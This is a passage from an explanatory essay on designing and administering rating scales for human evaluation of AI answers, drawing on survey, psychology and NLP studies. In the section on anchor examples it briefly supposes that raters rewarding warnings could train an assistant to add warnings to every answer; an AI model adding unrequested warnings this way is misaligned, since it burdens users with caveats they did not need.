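|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right price but leaves out the sales tax | 3, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Declines to give a medicine dose and suggests asking a pharmacist | 1, 6, 2, 5, 5, 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

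The first incident is a fair example of a 3. The second isn't an example of any point on the scale, since nobody gave it a 3 or a 4. A designer using a typical cut-off of 1.5 for the standard deviation would discard it.

Discarding the pharmacist answer causes a problem when the scale is for AI answers. People disagree about it because they want different things from an assistant, and if the finished scale has no example of a refusal, raters will keep disagreeing whenever they see one. A developer with a policy on medical questions would do better to write that policy into the descriptions.

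### What the extra work achieves

Early comparisons found a small advantage at best for behavioural scales. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on three kinds of scale. The scales with behavioural examples did somewhat better on three of four measures than the same scales without examples, and better than scales for personal traits.

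*A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales Are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* compared a behavioural scale borrowed from another workplace with a simpler numbered one. Raters agreed with each other slightly more and felt more confident about their ratings on the behavioural scale, but they were less lenient and better at telling people apart on the simpler one. The article suggests that the borrowed scale had these weaknesses because the raters hadn't helped to build it and some of its examples didn't suit their workplace. Contractors who rate AI answers also usually work from a guide that somebody else wrote, perhaps for another kind of task.

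In 1980 Frank Landy and James Farr, who had both published work on behavioural scales, judged the gains so small that they called for a moratorium on research into rating scales. Alan Colquitt, Kevin Murphy and Rob Ollander-Krane recount this in *Background to the Debate*, which covers a 2015 debate among organisational psychologists. They add that later reviews found some advantages in user acceptance of such scales, but little evidence of more reliable or valid ratings. The three were arguing for abolishing performance ratings, so they had reason to stress failures. But Hoffman (2012) also notes that researchers have found the results of scale design disappointing, and the National Research Council reports a similar consensus that format makes very little difference as long as the qualities to be rated and the anchor descriptions are clearly defined.

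In some of the comparisons, researchers used the behavioural method to work out the qualities for both scales, then printed examples on only one, so the plain scale had also benefited from the collecting and sorting. These studies suggest that printing the examples adds little once that work has been done. They can't show that a scale written quickly, without that work, would have done as well.

Rating employees also differs from rating AI answers. A supervisor has to recall a year's work and may dread telling someone about a low rating. Murphy and Jeanette Cleveland argued in 1995 that supervisors' main problem was motivation rather than a lack of knowledge or tools, and no description of a scale point can fix that. A rater of AI answers has the whole answer on the screen and will never meet whoever is responsible for it, so clear wording may help these raters more than it helped supervisors.

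Examples printed on a scale can also bias ratings. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (1987), 180 people watched videotaped lectures and rated them on scales that contained examples of either good or bad teaching. Every example had happened on the tape but was untypical of the lecturer. The ratings shifted towards the examples, so scales with good examples produced better ratings. The shift was similar whether people read the scale before or after watching, which suggests that the examples distorted what people remembered rather than what they noticed while watching. The effect may be weaker when raters can reread the answer, but few people reread a very long one.

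The National Research Council describes a related risk, that raters may look only for the behaviours on the scale. If a guide illustrated a 5 with the warning about queues in answer C, raters might reward warnings in general, and an assistant trained on their ratings might add warnings to every answer. Examples from several unrelated tasks should make this less likely.

### How many points to describe

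A designer can save effort by describing only the ends of the scale, or the ends and the middle. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) described the ends and the middle in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, a study of whether AI models plan better biomedical analyses when they can use a package of research skills. Two experts rated 21 outputs from 1 to 7, 9 of them produced without the package and 12 with it. A 1 meant "very poor or strongly disagree", a 4 meant "neutral or partially acceptable" and a 7 meant "excellent or strongly agree".

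On overall quality, the outputs averaged 5.11 without the package and 5.50 with it. Both averages fall between 4 and 7, where the scale has no descriptions, so the experts had to decide for themselves what separates a 5 from a 6. Their ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two averages. The intraclass correlation for a single rating was −0.15, so one expert's rating was essentially useless for predicting the other's.

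The missing descriptions may have contributed to this, but the study can't show that they did because no raters used a fully described scale. Yao and colleagues note that negative values can occur in small samples when the outputs are of similar quality. If nearly everything deserves a 5 or a 6, even modest disagreement between raters outweighs the differences in quality. Each description is also used for two kinds of question. "Neutral" makes sense as a reply to a statement, but calling an analysis "partially acceptable" means something is wrong with it.

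Survey research mostly favours describing every point. Maitland (2009), in *Should I label all scale points or just the end points*, reviews the evidence on attitude questions. In one study of American election surveys, seven-point scales with a label on every point had a reliability of 0.719, against 0.506 for those with labels only at the ends. The labels may not explain all of this difference, because the study compared 11 scales with 26 others that covered different questions. A meta-analysis of 1,023 questions from 87 experiments provides stronger evidence that full labelling improves reliability. It found no significant effect on validity, which is whether the questions measured what they should.

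Labels may raise reliability partly by encouraging habits in how raters choose points. In *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010) reasoned that words attract attention, so people drift towards labelled points. They predicted that more people would choose the ends when only the ends had labels, and that more would choose the points in between when every point had one. They tested scales of four to seven points, with and without full labelling, in an online survey of 1,207 people, and format strongly affected how the answers spread. A designer who adds descriptions to 2, 3, 4 and 5 halfway through a project might therefore see fewer 1s and 6s even if the AI answers haven't changed.

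People don't read all the labels on a scale. *How Do Respondents Attend to Verbal Labels in Rating Scales?* reports two eye-tracking experiments with 47 participants each, one using five-point scales and the other seven-point scales. In both, ratings were more reliable when every point had a label, but the more labels a scale had, the less likely people were to look at any particular one. Those labels were presumably a few words long. Raters who see the same six sentences hundreds of times will probably stop reading them, so each sentence should be short enough to remember.

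The best way to label a scale may depend on its length. Menold and Kemper (2015) gave 741 German adults a questionnaire about their emotions in several formats. Two formats gave acceptable results on every measure of quality: a five-point scale with labels only at the ends, and a seven-point scale with a label on every point. A six-point scale falls between these lengths. Maitland quotes the survey methodologist Floyd Fowler's remark that it is hard to think of adjectives for more than five or six points, so six is about the most points that can comfortably all be labelled.

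Two theses from Middle Tennessee State University compared scales with five behavioural examples to scales with three. In *Does Defining More Anchors on Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales Increase Rater Accuracy* (Iseral, 2020), people recruited online rated videos of job interviews. Those given five examples were less prone to rate too high or too low, but the number of examples made no difference on the other measures of accuracy. In *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, people rated six professors, and the number of examples made no significant difference at all.

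The reasons to describe every point on a scale from 1 to 6 are that the ratings are more reliable and that it takes only four more sentences than describing just the ends. The accuracy of the ratings may not change much. A designer who describes only the ends should at least make them definite. Maitland recommends "completely dissatisfied" over "dissatisfied" because an end point needs to be a fixed place. For the same reason, "unusable", the reported low end in Project Lily, is a better label than "poor".

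### Stronger words at the top

If most answers are decent, the wording of the top points affects the ratings more than the wording of the other points. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, report a large field experiment on this in an online labour market where clients hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and translation. The average rating there had risen from below 4 stars to about 4.8 in nine years, and nearly everyone had top marks.

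For 90 days in the summer of 2018, the platform added one question to the form that clients fill in after a job. It randomly assigned clients to different versions of the question, each with six choices, and about 67,000 of them submitted feedback. In this table's averages, the lowest choice counts as 0 and the highest as 5.

| Version | Choices | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.59 |
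| Adjectives | Terrible, Mediocre, Good, Great, Phenomenal, Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Compared with others the client has hired | From "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" through "Average" (third) to "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| Compared with expectations | From "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

When the choices were bare numbers, 80.6% of ratings were 5s, but no version with words had more than 35.8% at the top. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the question was identical ("How would you rate this freelancer overall?") and only the choices differed. Garg and Johari attribute the difference to clients' dislike of feeling dishonest. On that market, a 5 had come to mean that nothing went wrong, so clients could give one to a mediocre freelancer without feeling dishonest, but it is harder to call the same person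 the best possible freelancer.

A wider spread of ratings is useful only if it reflects real differences. Judging by whom clients hired again, the worded scale separated very good freelancers from satisfactory ones. Freelancers with the top rating on that scale, which compared them with others, were rehired by the same client 1.56 times as often as the average freelancer, versus 1.18 times for those with a 5 on the numbered scale.

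Two variations on the comparison with others had smaller effects. In one, the form included a note that the client's rating would not affect the freelancer's score, and the average hardly changed (3.78). In the other, the choices appeared in random order and the average fell to 3.46, partly because some clients tended to pick the first choice.

The average ratings did not rise during the 90 days, but Garg and Johari estimate that someone who gives 100 ratings may end up a full point more generous. Few clients rate that many freelancers, but a contractor can rate 100 AI answers in a few days, so the effect of strong wording might wear off much sooner. However, contractors aren't rating a freelancer who needs the work, so their ratings may be less inflated to begin with.

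All the verbal versions had two negative choices, one neutral and three positive. The constructed scale has two points for each band, but a developer whose assistant rarely fails could use one point for problem answers, two for typical ones and three for exceptional ones.

### Typical of what?

In Garg and Johari's experiment, more than 80% of freelancers were rated "Above Average" or better on the verbal scales. That can happen if a few terrible freelancers lower the average, but it seems more likely that many clients used the words as general praise without comparing anyone. Raters could likewise take "typical" in the constructed scale to mean typical of what current AI models produce, or to mean that the answer meets some fixed standard of adequacy. The National Research Council calls the first kind of rating norm-referenced and the second criterion-referenced.

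The two readings come apart as models improve. Suppose every answer faces a checklist of ten requirements, and raters give 3.5 on average to an answer that meets the typical number. Every two requirements above or below that number are worth one point:

rating = 3.5 + (requirements met − typical number) / 2

Raters who judge by current models update the number they treat as typical with each generation of models. Raters with a fixed standard keep it at 5, the typical number for the first generation. This table compares one old answer, which meets six requirements, with the average answer of each generation.

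| Generation | Requirements met by its average answer | Old answer, judged by current models | Average answer, judged by current models | Old answer, fixed standard | Average answer, fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Second | 7 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Third | 9 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

When raters compare answers with those of current models, the same old answer falls from "typical" to "problem". The average for each new generation stays at 3.5, so a chart of average ratings would be flat even as the models got much better. With a fixed standard, the old answer keeps its 4.0 and the chart rises until it reaches 6, the rating for meeting all ten requirements. After that, the scale can't show further improvement or any difference between two assistants that both meet all the requirements.

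If half the raters follow each reading, one half gives the average third-generation answer 3.5 and the other half gives it 5.5. No rater has made a mistake, but someone checking the ratings would see a two-point disagreement and might suspect carelessness.

Descriptions often mix the fixed and relative readings. In *TADDLE*, a 3 is called "Average" but also has a fixed description that mentions minor errors and vague feedback. Once most AI-written reviews no longer have those faults, an average review will no longer fit that description. The constructed scale has the same flaw. A 4 is an answer the user can use unchanged, which is a fixed standard, but a 5 has to add something "most answers would lack". Answer C gets a 5 for its warning about traffic and queues, but it will become a 4 once most assistants add such a warning.

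A designer who wants a fixed standard can remove the comparison from the descriptions. They might describe a 5 as "adds something useful that the user didn't ask for" and call the middle band "adequate". This suits a developer who wants to track one assistant over several years. Ratings will cluster near 6 over time, and the designer will then need a harder scale with a new name so that nobody averages ratings from the two scales.

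A designer who wants raters to compare answers has to specify what to compare them with. The guide could define "typical" as typical of the 200 answers in the December 2026 set. Raters can't keep 200 answers in mind, so they also need a few examples from the set for each point, on varied tasks. As long as the set doesn't change, ratings from different months are relative to the same answers. If the designer replaces the set every year, the ratings show how an answer compares with others from its time, which is what someone choosing between this year's assistants wants to know. Each stored rating then needs the date of its set.

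Another way is to supply a reference answer for every prompt and give it a place on the scale. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024), a model judge scores answers from 1 to 10, with the reference set at about 8. An answer of roughly equal quality gets 7 to 9, and a better one scores above that. Raters then always compare an answer with another answer to the same question, which is much easier than remembering a set of example answers. But the references have to be equally good. If the reference for the flight question were answer B and the reference for the next prompt were as thorough as answer C, an 8 would mean something different for each prompt.

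Raters can shift from applying a fixed standard to comparing answers without noticing, as happened in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where scores drifted with the model's output. A developer can check for this by mixing some old answers into each new batch without labeling them as old. If answers that averaged 4.0 last year now average 3.4 under the same instructions, the raters have become 0.6 points stricter, and this year's new answers probably deserve higher ratings than they received.

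## How a rater arrives at a number

A rater has to compare each answer with something. She can use the anchor descriptions, but other answers from the same session, the last number she gave and any score visible on the screen can also affect her choice. A rater who starts comparing answers with each other may still be following the guide.

Suppose a rater is scoring answer C from the flight example, which gave the latest departure time and suggested leaving half an hour earlier. She reads the request and does the subtraction herself, so she knows the user has to leave by 12:20. Then she reads the answer and forms an impression, perhaps that it is better than the one she saw ten minutes ago, which said only "By 12:20". She uses the scale's descriptions to turn that impression into a number. The user could act on the answer unchanged, so it is at least a 4. The warning about traffic is useful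 and unusual, so she gives it a 5. She doesn't give it a 6 because she thinks it should also have mentioned the security queue.

Some raters probably choose a score before they look at the descriptions of what each number means, if they look at them at all, and some barely read the answer. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate stories of up to 150 words on four qualities. One worker's median time was 13 seconds per story. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers with a median below 40 seconds.

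Three English teachers who did the same job took 70 seconds on average for stories by people and 87 seconds for stories by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They didn't know a machine had written the second batch and spent time trying to work out what the author could have meant.

### Comparing an answer with the rest of the session

Range-frequency theory describes how the other items in a session affect the rating of any one of them. Its originator, the psychologist Allen Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, treats a rating as a compromise between two comparisons:

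J = wR + (1 − w)F

For an AI answer, R is its position between the worst (0) and best (1) answers in the session. F is the share of the session's answers that are worse. The weight w, also between 0 and 1, sets how much R counts relative to F. The result, J, runs from 0 to 1, and 1 + 5J converts it to a scale from 1 to 6.

Suppose we could measure quality from 0 to 100, and a session's answers range from 20 to 100. An answer of quality 60 is halfway along that range, so R = 0.5. If 80% of the session's answers are worse and w = 0.5, then J = 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 and the rating is 4.25. If only 20% are worse, J = 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 and the rating is 2.75. After rounding, the same answer gets a 4 in a weak session and a 3 in a strong one.

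| Share of the session's answers that are worse | Rating if only the range counts (w = 1) | Rating if both count equally (w = 0.5) | Rating if only the rank counts (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5 |

A single extreme answer can also change the other ratings. If one answer of quality 0 appears in a long session, the range becomes 0 to 100 and R for the answer of quality 60 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With w = 0.5, that answer's rating goes up by 0.25, although its rank has hardly changed.

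The formula also gives the average rating for a whole session. On average an answer is better than about half of the others, so F averages 0.5 whatever the answers are like, and only R can move the average:

average rating = 3.5 + 5w × (average quality − midpoint of the range) / length of the range

If every answer improves by 20 points, the average quality and the midpoint both rise by 20, so the average rating stays the same. This also happens when raters judge each generation of models by its own standard.

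Parducci tested this with money. Participants won small sums and rated how satisfying each one was, from 1 to 7. One group's sums ran from 1 to 21 cents and were mostly large, while the other's ran from 7 to 27 cents and were mostly small. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w = 0.5, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5. It also predicts that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins would lower the average rating to 4.0, because every other sum would look smaller next to 30 cents. Adding a few brilliant answers to a session could lower its average rating in the same way.

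Experiments have also supported the theory for ratings of lifted weights, the sweetness of lemonade and the sizes of squares. In one experiment, the rating of a mid-sized square on a six-point scale changed by more than a point depending on the other squares. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied the theory to a task closer to rating AI answers, rating hypothetical students based on their exam scores.

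None of those items could be right or wrong in the way an answer can, and the formula has no term for anchor descriptions. Answer D would make the user miss bag drop, so it fits the description of a 1 in any session. The rest of the session probably matters more where the wording leaves room for judgement, such as when a rater must decide whether an extra is one that "most answers would lack".

### Machine-written stories with and without human ones

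Experiments by Karpinska and colleagues show what can happen when raters see only one kind of text. The researchers took 200 writing prompts, each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, and collected three ratings per story on scales from 1 to 5. Some raters saw only human stories, on one of three days. Others saw only GPT-2 stories, and another group rated both stories for a prompt side by side. No rater took part in more than one version of the experiment.

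| Average rating | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories alone, three days | 4.11, 3.92, 4.05 | 3.71, 3.71, 3.46 | 3.37, 3.73, 3.42 |
| GPT-2 stories alone | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Human stories, side by side | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 stories, side by side | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |

When rated separately, the GPT-2 stories and the human stories from the third day scored almost equally on relevance and likability. When raters saw them side by side, the human stories scored 0.79 points higher on relevance and 0.49 higher on likability. Most of the change came from lower ratings for the GPT-2 stories, whose relevance rating fell from 3.44 to 2.70 beside a better story.

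The range of stories seen in a session can't fully explain the ratings, because most workers rated only one or two stories and had little to compare them with. They may not have known how relevant a story could reasonably be until they saw one written by a human. The scale also gave little guidance, since only its ends had labels ("lowest" and "highest").

The teachers rated the human and GPT-2 stories separately and still told them apart, giving them average relevance scores of 3.82 and 2.54. They had read 200 human stories the week before they got the GPT-2 ones, so they could remember what a good story looked like. They also read more carefully than many of the workers. Even so, they said they had to readjust their scale for the second batch and would have found it easier with both stories on the screen.

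### A score on the screen

A reference answer gives raters something to compare with, but any score attached to it may also influence them. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested this with 77 online workers. Each worker judged 50 sets of chatbot replies for readability and coherence and could enter any number, with no upper limit. About half also saw a reference reply from the original conversation, with a score of 100 for each quality. The researchers also varied whether workers rated the two qualities on one screen or on separate screens.

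| Layout | Reference with a score of 100 | Average rating | Agreement on readability (ICC) | Agreement on coherence (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities on one screen | No | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both qualities on one screen | Yes | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One quality per screen | No | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One quality per screen | Yes | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The workers who saw the 100 gave higher ratings in both layouts, as the anchoring effect would predict. Taking more time didn't prevent this. With both qualities on one screen, workers who took longer than average gave 72.35 with the reference and 39.65 without it, while the quicker workers' ratings hardly differed (73.53 and 71.19). These groups had only 7 to 11 people each, so the contrast may be due to chance.

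Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons when raters saw a scored reference, but raters can agree more because they all lean towards the same number, without judging the replies any better. The reference also indicated how large the numbers should be. Without it, a worker had to decide whether a decent reply deserved 7, 70 or 700. A scale from 1 to 6 already sets the range, so the effect there may be smaller.

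Santhanam and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reference reply's score or its text had moved the ratings. A designer can show a reference reply without a score to keep the benefit of the text and avoid the risk from the score.

### The influence of the previous answer

The previous answer can influence a rating more than the rest of the session does. A strong answer may make the next one look worse, which psychologists call a contrast effect. It may also raise the next rating, because the rater starts from the number she just gave and doesn't adjust enough. This is assimilation, a form of the anchoring effect. A rater can also commit the gambler's fallacy and avoid giving a third 5 in a row because three in a row seems unlikely.

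Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in existing data. In the largest dataset, online workers had scored machine translations on a 100-point slider. There were 12 sets of 100 items, and at least 15 people had rated each set, all in the same order. The researchers fitted this equation:

rating = β₀ + β₁ × (rater's previous rating) + β₂ × (translation's average rating from many workers) + random error

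β₁ is zero if the previous item makes no difference. Assimilation makes it positive, and contrast or the gambler's fallacy makes it negative. β₁ was 0.030 for the most reliable workers, so a rating one standard deviation higher was followed by one 0.03 standard deviations higher. It was 0.192 for workers whose ratings the quality checks had rejected. Among the reliable workers, the effect faded within each set, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still deciding how to use the scale at the start.

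Mathur and colleagues also compared ratings of translations that followed a poor one with ratings of translations that followed a good one, and found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. The gap was still 0.12 when they averaged 15 workers' ratings. They apparently didn't adjust for the quality of the later translations, so chance differences in quality may explain some of the gap.

Two other datasets in the same study asked workers to choose between two options, for example whether or not one sentence follows from another. There β₁ was negative, so workers tended to switch labels from one item to the next. A scale from 1 to 6 falls between 2 and 100 options, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, also found that people's judgements depend on the order in which they see the items.

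Ratings can shift towards the last translation and still be lower in a session full of good items, as Parducci's theory predicts. When people identify sounds or lengths in the laboratory, their responses shift towards the item just before and away from earlier ones.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), people scored Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One rater noticed a contrast effect in her own scoring. She thought that after several subjective texts in a row, she had started looking for signs of objectivity and had scored the next text as more objective than she otherwise would have.

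### Rating the same answer twice

Raters often give a different number when they see the same answer again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI answers from 1 to 5, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same number in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Karpinska and colleagues asked two teachers to re-rate the most disputed stories, and the teachers contradicted themselves in about 20% of cases.

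People can be inconsistent when they rate things by personal taste. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again, even after a short interval. It also cites a finding that very good and very bad ratings are more stable than those in between.

Rounding can explain some of that pattern. Suppose a rater's impression of an answer varies from one reading to the next with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and she rounds it to the nearest whole number. An answer that strikes her as a 4.5 on average is equally likely to get a 4 or a 5, so even a tiny change in her impression can alter the rating. If her average impression is 4.0, it has to shift by half a point to change the rating. If it is 6.0, the rating can only move down, because 6 is the top of the scale.

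| Average impression | Chance of the same number on both readings |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 64% |
| 4.25 | 57% |
| 4.5 | 49% |
| 6.0 | 81% |

A standard deviation of 0.4 is not unusually large. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored translations from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and scored some of them twice. When they saw one translation at a time, their two scores for the same translation differed by 9.7 points on average. On a scale from 1 to 6, that is about half a point, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4.

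A finer scale doesn't make the rater more certain. If she rates the same answer twice, she will change her number more often on a scale from 0 to 100 than on a six-point scale, but usually by a small amount. On six points she often gives the same number again, but sometimes moves a whole point. That matters if the move crosses a pass mark. If 4 is a pass and 3 a fail, an answer that seems to her like a 3.5 passes about half the time.

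Ratings can change much more over several months. Gailit and colleagues had two raters score 250 texts again after four months. The correlations between their first and second scores were only 0.58 and 0.42, and in the second round the raters agreed more closely with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores. Most of the texts were included because their original scores had been far apart, so the first scores probably contained more mistakes than usual. But some scores changed even on texts that everybody had agreed on, mostly by no more than 25 points. The raters recognised some of the texts but didn't remember the scores they had given.

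A developer can measure a rater's consistency by including unannounced repeats in later sessions, but needs more than a handful. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist and colleagues (2026) had five experts judge 35 outputs of an AI agent, five of them repeats. With so few repeats, one changed judgement on a given quality lowers an expert's match rate by 20 percentage points.

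Elangovan and colleagues suggest asking the same person several times, discarding ratings that differ too much and keeping the most neutral of the rest, a method borrowed from recommendation systems. For AI answers, this method would pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, so a plain average seems better. A second rating from somebody else is usually more useful than a repeat from the same person, because it also helps even out stable differences between raters.

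### Arranging a session

Much of this variation comes from which answers a rater sees and when, and the developer controls both. The most important step is to include equal numbers of answers from every assistant being compared in each session. Raters then judge each assistant against the same mixture of answers. If they saw only answers from an improved version, they would compare those answers with each other, and the scores could miss the improvement.

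Each rater should see the answers in a separate random order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend. If fifteen raters all see a mediocre answer straight after an excellent one, their ratings may all have the same error, and averaging won't remove it. With fifteen different orders, the errors mostly cancel. A shared order does less harm if the developer only wants each assistant's average over many answers, provided the order mixes the assistants well. It does more harm when the individual ratings are used to train a reward model.

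At the start of a session, a rater doesn't know how good or bad the answers will get. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle their ratings. A developer can start with about that many practice answers, from very poor to excellent, and leave the practice ratings out of the results. The worst and best practice answers should match the descriptions of 1 and 6, because raters who practice on nothing better than "quite good" answers would learn to give those a 6.

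Letting raters go back and change early scores also helps, and Zouhar and colleagues allowed this. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) points out that competition judges often can't revise their scores and have to rely on memory.

The choice between showing raters one answer at a time and showing them several is less clear-cut. Zouhar and colleagues tested screens with one to four Japanese translations of the same English text. The translations came from nine machine systems and a professional translator. The scores in this table are out of 100, and the last column averages the results for all ten sources.

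| Translations per screen | Seconds per passage | Errors marked per passage | Difference when the same person re-rates | Difference between two people | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 20.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 19.0 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which took 31% less time than showing one at a time and gave the best agreement between raters. A strong translation lowered the scores of those beside it by only about 0.5 points out of 100, less than they had feared.

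The table also shows that people marked fewer errors and gave scores 4 to 7 points higher when several translations were on the screen. They may have judged more fairly once they saw how hard the text was to translate, or they may have read each translation less carefully. Either way, a developer who switches from one answer per screen to three shouldn't compare the new averages with the old ones. Raters may also struggle to hold several very long answers in mind together. When asked for the most translations they could handle at once, the raters said two, three or four.

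The number of questions on the screen can also affect a rater's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The results changed significantly when the two questions were on separate screens.

Raters shouldn't know which assistant wrote an answer, because a rater who expects one model to be better may score its answers higher. Removing the name isn't enough if the model always appears in the same position, so Elangovan and colleagues advise shuffling the positions too. *TreeReview* (2025) showed its evaluators anonymous AI-written peer reviews in random order. A rater who has read hundreds of answers may still recognise a model by its habits, such as frequent bullet points or a standard greeting.

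## Leniency, central tendency and other rating errors

Some differences between raters last from one session to the next, however carefully the developer arranges the answers. One rater gives high scores to nearly everything, while another rarely gives them. In this made-up table, three raters score the same six answers from 1 to 6.

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 | Mean | Standard deviation |
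|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.89 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.41 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.55 |

Rater A is lenient and gives higher numbers than other raters would for the same answers. Rater B is severe and gives lower ones. Rater C shows central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, and C's ratings have the smallest standard deviation.

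The raters broadly agree about which answers are better. Whenever two raters both score a pair of answers differently, theyiput the same answer ahead, and A's and B's ratings correlate at 0.95. But B gives a 4 to answer 3, B's second best, while A gives a 4 to answer 6, which B rates worst. If a developer sent one assistant's answers to A and another's to B, the assistant rated by A would have an advantage of about two points because of the choice of rater.

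A researcher can measure leniency against the midpoint of the scale or against the raters' average, and the two methods may disagree. C's mean is exactly at the midpoint of 3.5, so C looks neutral by the first method, but the three raters together average 3.8, so C looks slightly severe by the second. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980), a review of research on rating errors, points out that the midpoint method assumes that average performance belongs in the middle of the scale. Employers try to raise average performance above the middle by hiring and training good people, and AI developers try to do the same with each new model.

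A 1 to 6 scale has no midpoint, so central tendency shows up as a cluster of 3s and 4s, as in C's row. A mean near 3.5 isn't enough to show it, because a rater who gives three 1s and three 6s has the same mean as C. A small standard deviation isn't enough either, because a rater who gives only 5s and 6s also has one. Saal and colleagues call clustering anywhere on the scale "restriction of range" and keep "central tendency" for clustering around the middle. Both make it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. Language models that act as judges also tend to avoid extreme scores, according to research cited in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026).

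### Why raters lean one way

Raters can differ in severity without being careless. In *VetScore* (2026), veterinary students and practitioners scored how harmful claims from answers to veterinary questions could be. Some annotators needed a claim to be much more dangerous than others did before they gave it a higher score. The researchers concluded that the annotators used the scale differently rather than inconsistently. A severe rater on that task may take harm more seriously.

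Central tendency can be a sensible strategy for a rater who is unsure and expects her ratings to be compared with other people's. Suppose the other raters' consensus is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. Always giving a 3 will put her within one point of it half the time, compared with a third of the time if she always gives a 1. A company that penalises raters for straying from the consensus therefore encourages them to choose 3 and 4.

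Other incentives push ratings up. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, a study of supervisors' ratings, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues describe a theory in which supervisors' own goals and office politics distort the ratings they give. On the freelance market where ratings averaged about 4.8 stars, clients were judging people whose income depended on those ratings.

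A contractor who rates AI answers doesn't have to worry about disappointing anyone, but giving a high score may take less work. In *TADDLE*, for example, only scores below 4 needed a defect tag. Reporting a factual error also takes more effort than missing it, because the rater has to find it first.

A response style is a person's habitual way of using rating scales, whatever they measure. Response styles vary somewhat by culture. In surveys of school students, Americans chose the ends of scales slightly more often than Japanese and Chinese students, who chose the middle slightly more often. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which directly affects their answers to agree/disagree items but should matter less on a scale that describes levels of quality.

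A preference for the middle can look like severity when the answers are good. Suppose a rater's habit changes the number an answer deserves according to this formula:

rating = 3.5 + *s* × (deserved rating − 3.5)

A rater with *s* = 1 gives each answer the rating it deserves, while a rater with *s* = 0.6 gives ratings closer to the middle of the scale. Raters with *s* = 0.6 give an average of 4.4 to an answer that deserves a 5, and 2.6 to one that deserves a 2. If a developer's English-speaking raters had an *s* of 1 and its Japanese-speaking raters had an *s* of 0.6, an assistant that deserved a 5 in both languages would seem 0.6 points worse in Japanese, and one that deserved a 2 in both would seem 0.6 points better. Adding a constant to every Japanese rating therefore wouldn't fix the comparison.

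National averages say little about any one rater, such as the Italian annotator who never gave five stars to a video description.

### Halo

A halo error occurs when a rater lets one impression of an answer affect the ratings of its separate qualities. In the flight example, answer D was friendly and clearly worded but would have made the user miss bag drop. A rater who judged each quality separately might give it a 6 for tone, a 5 for clarity and a 1 for correctness, while one who liked the answer overall might give it a 5 for all three.

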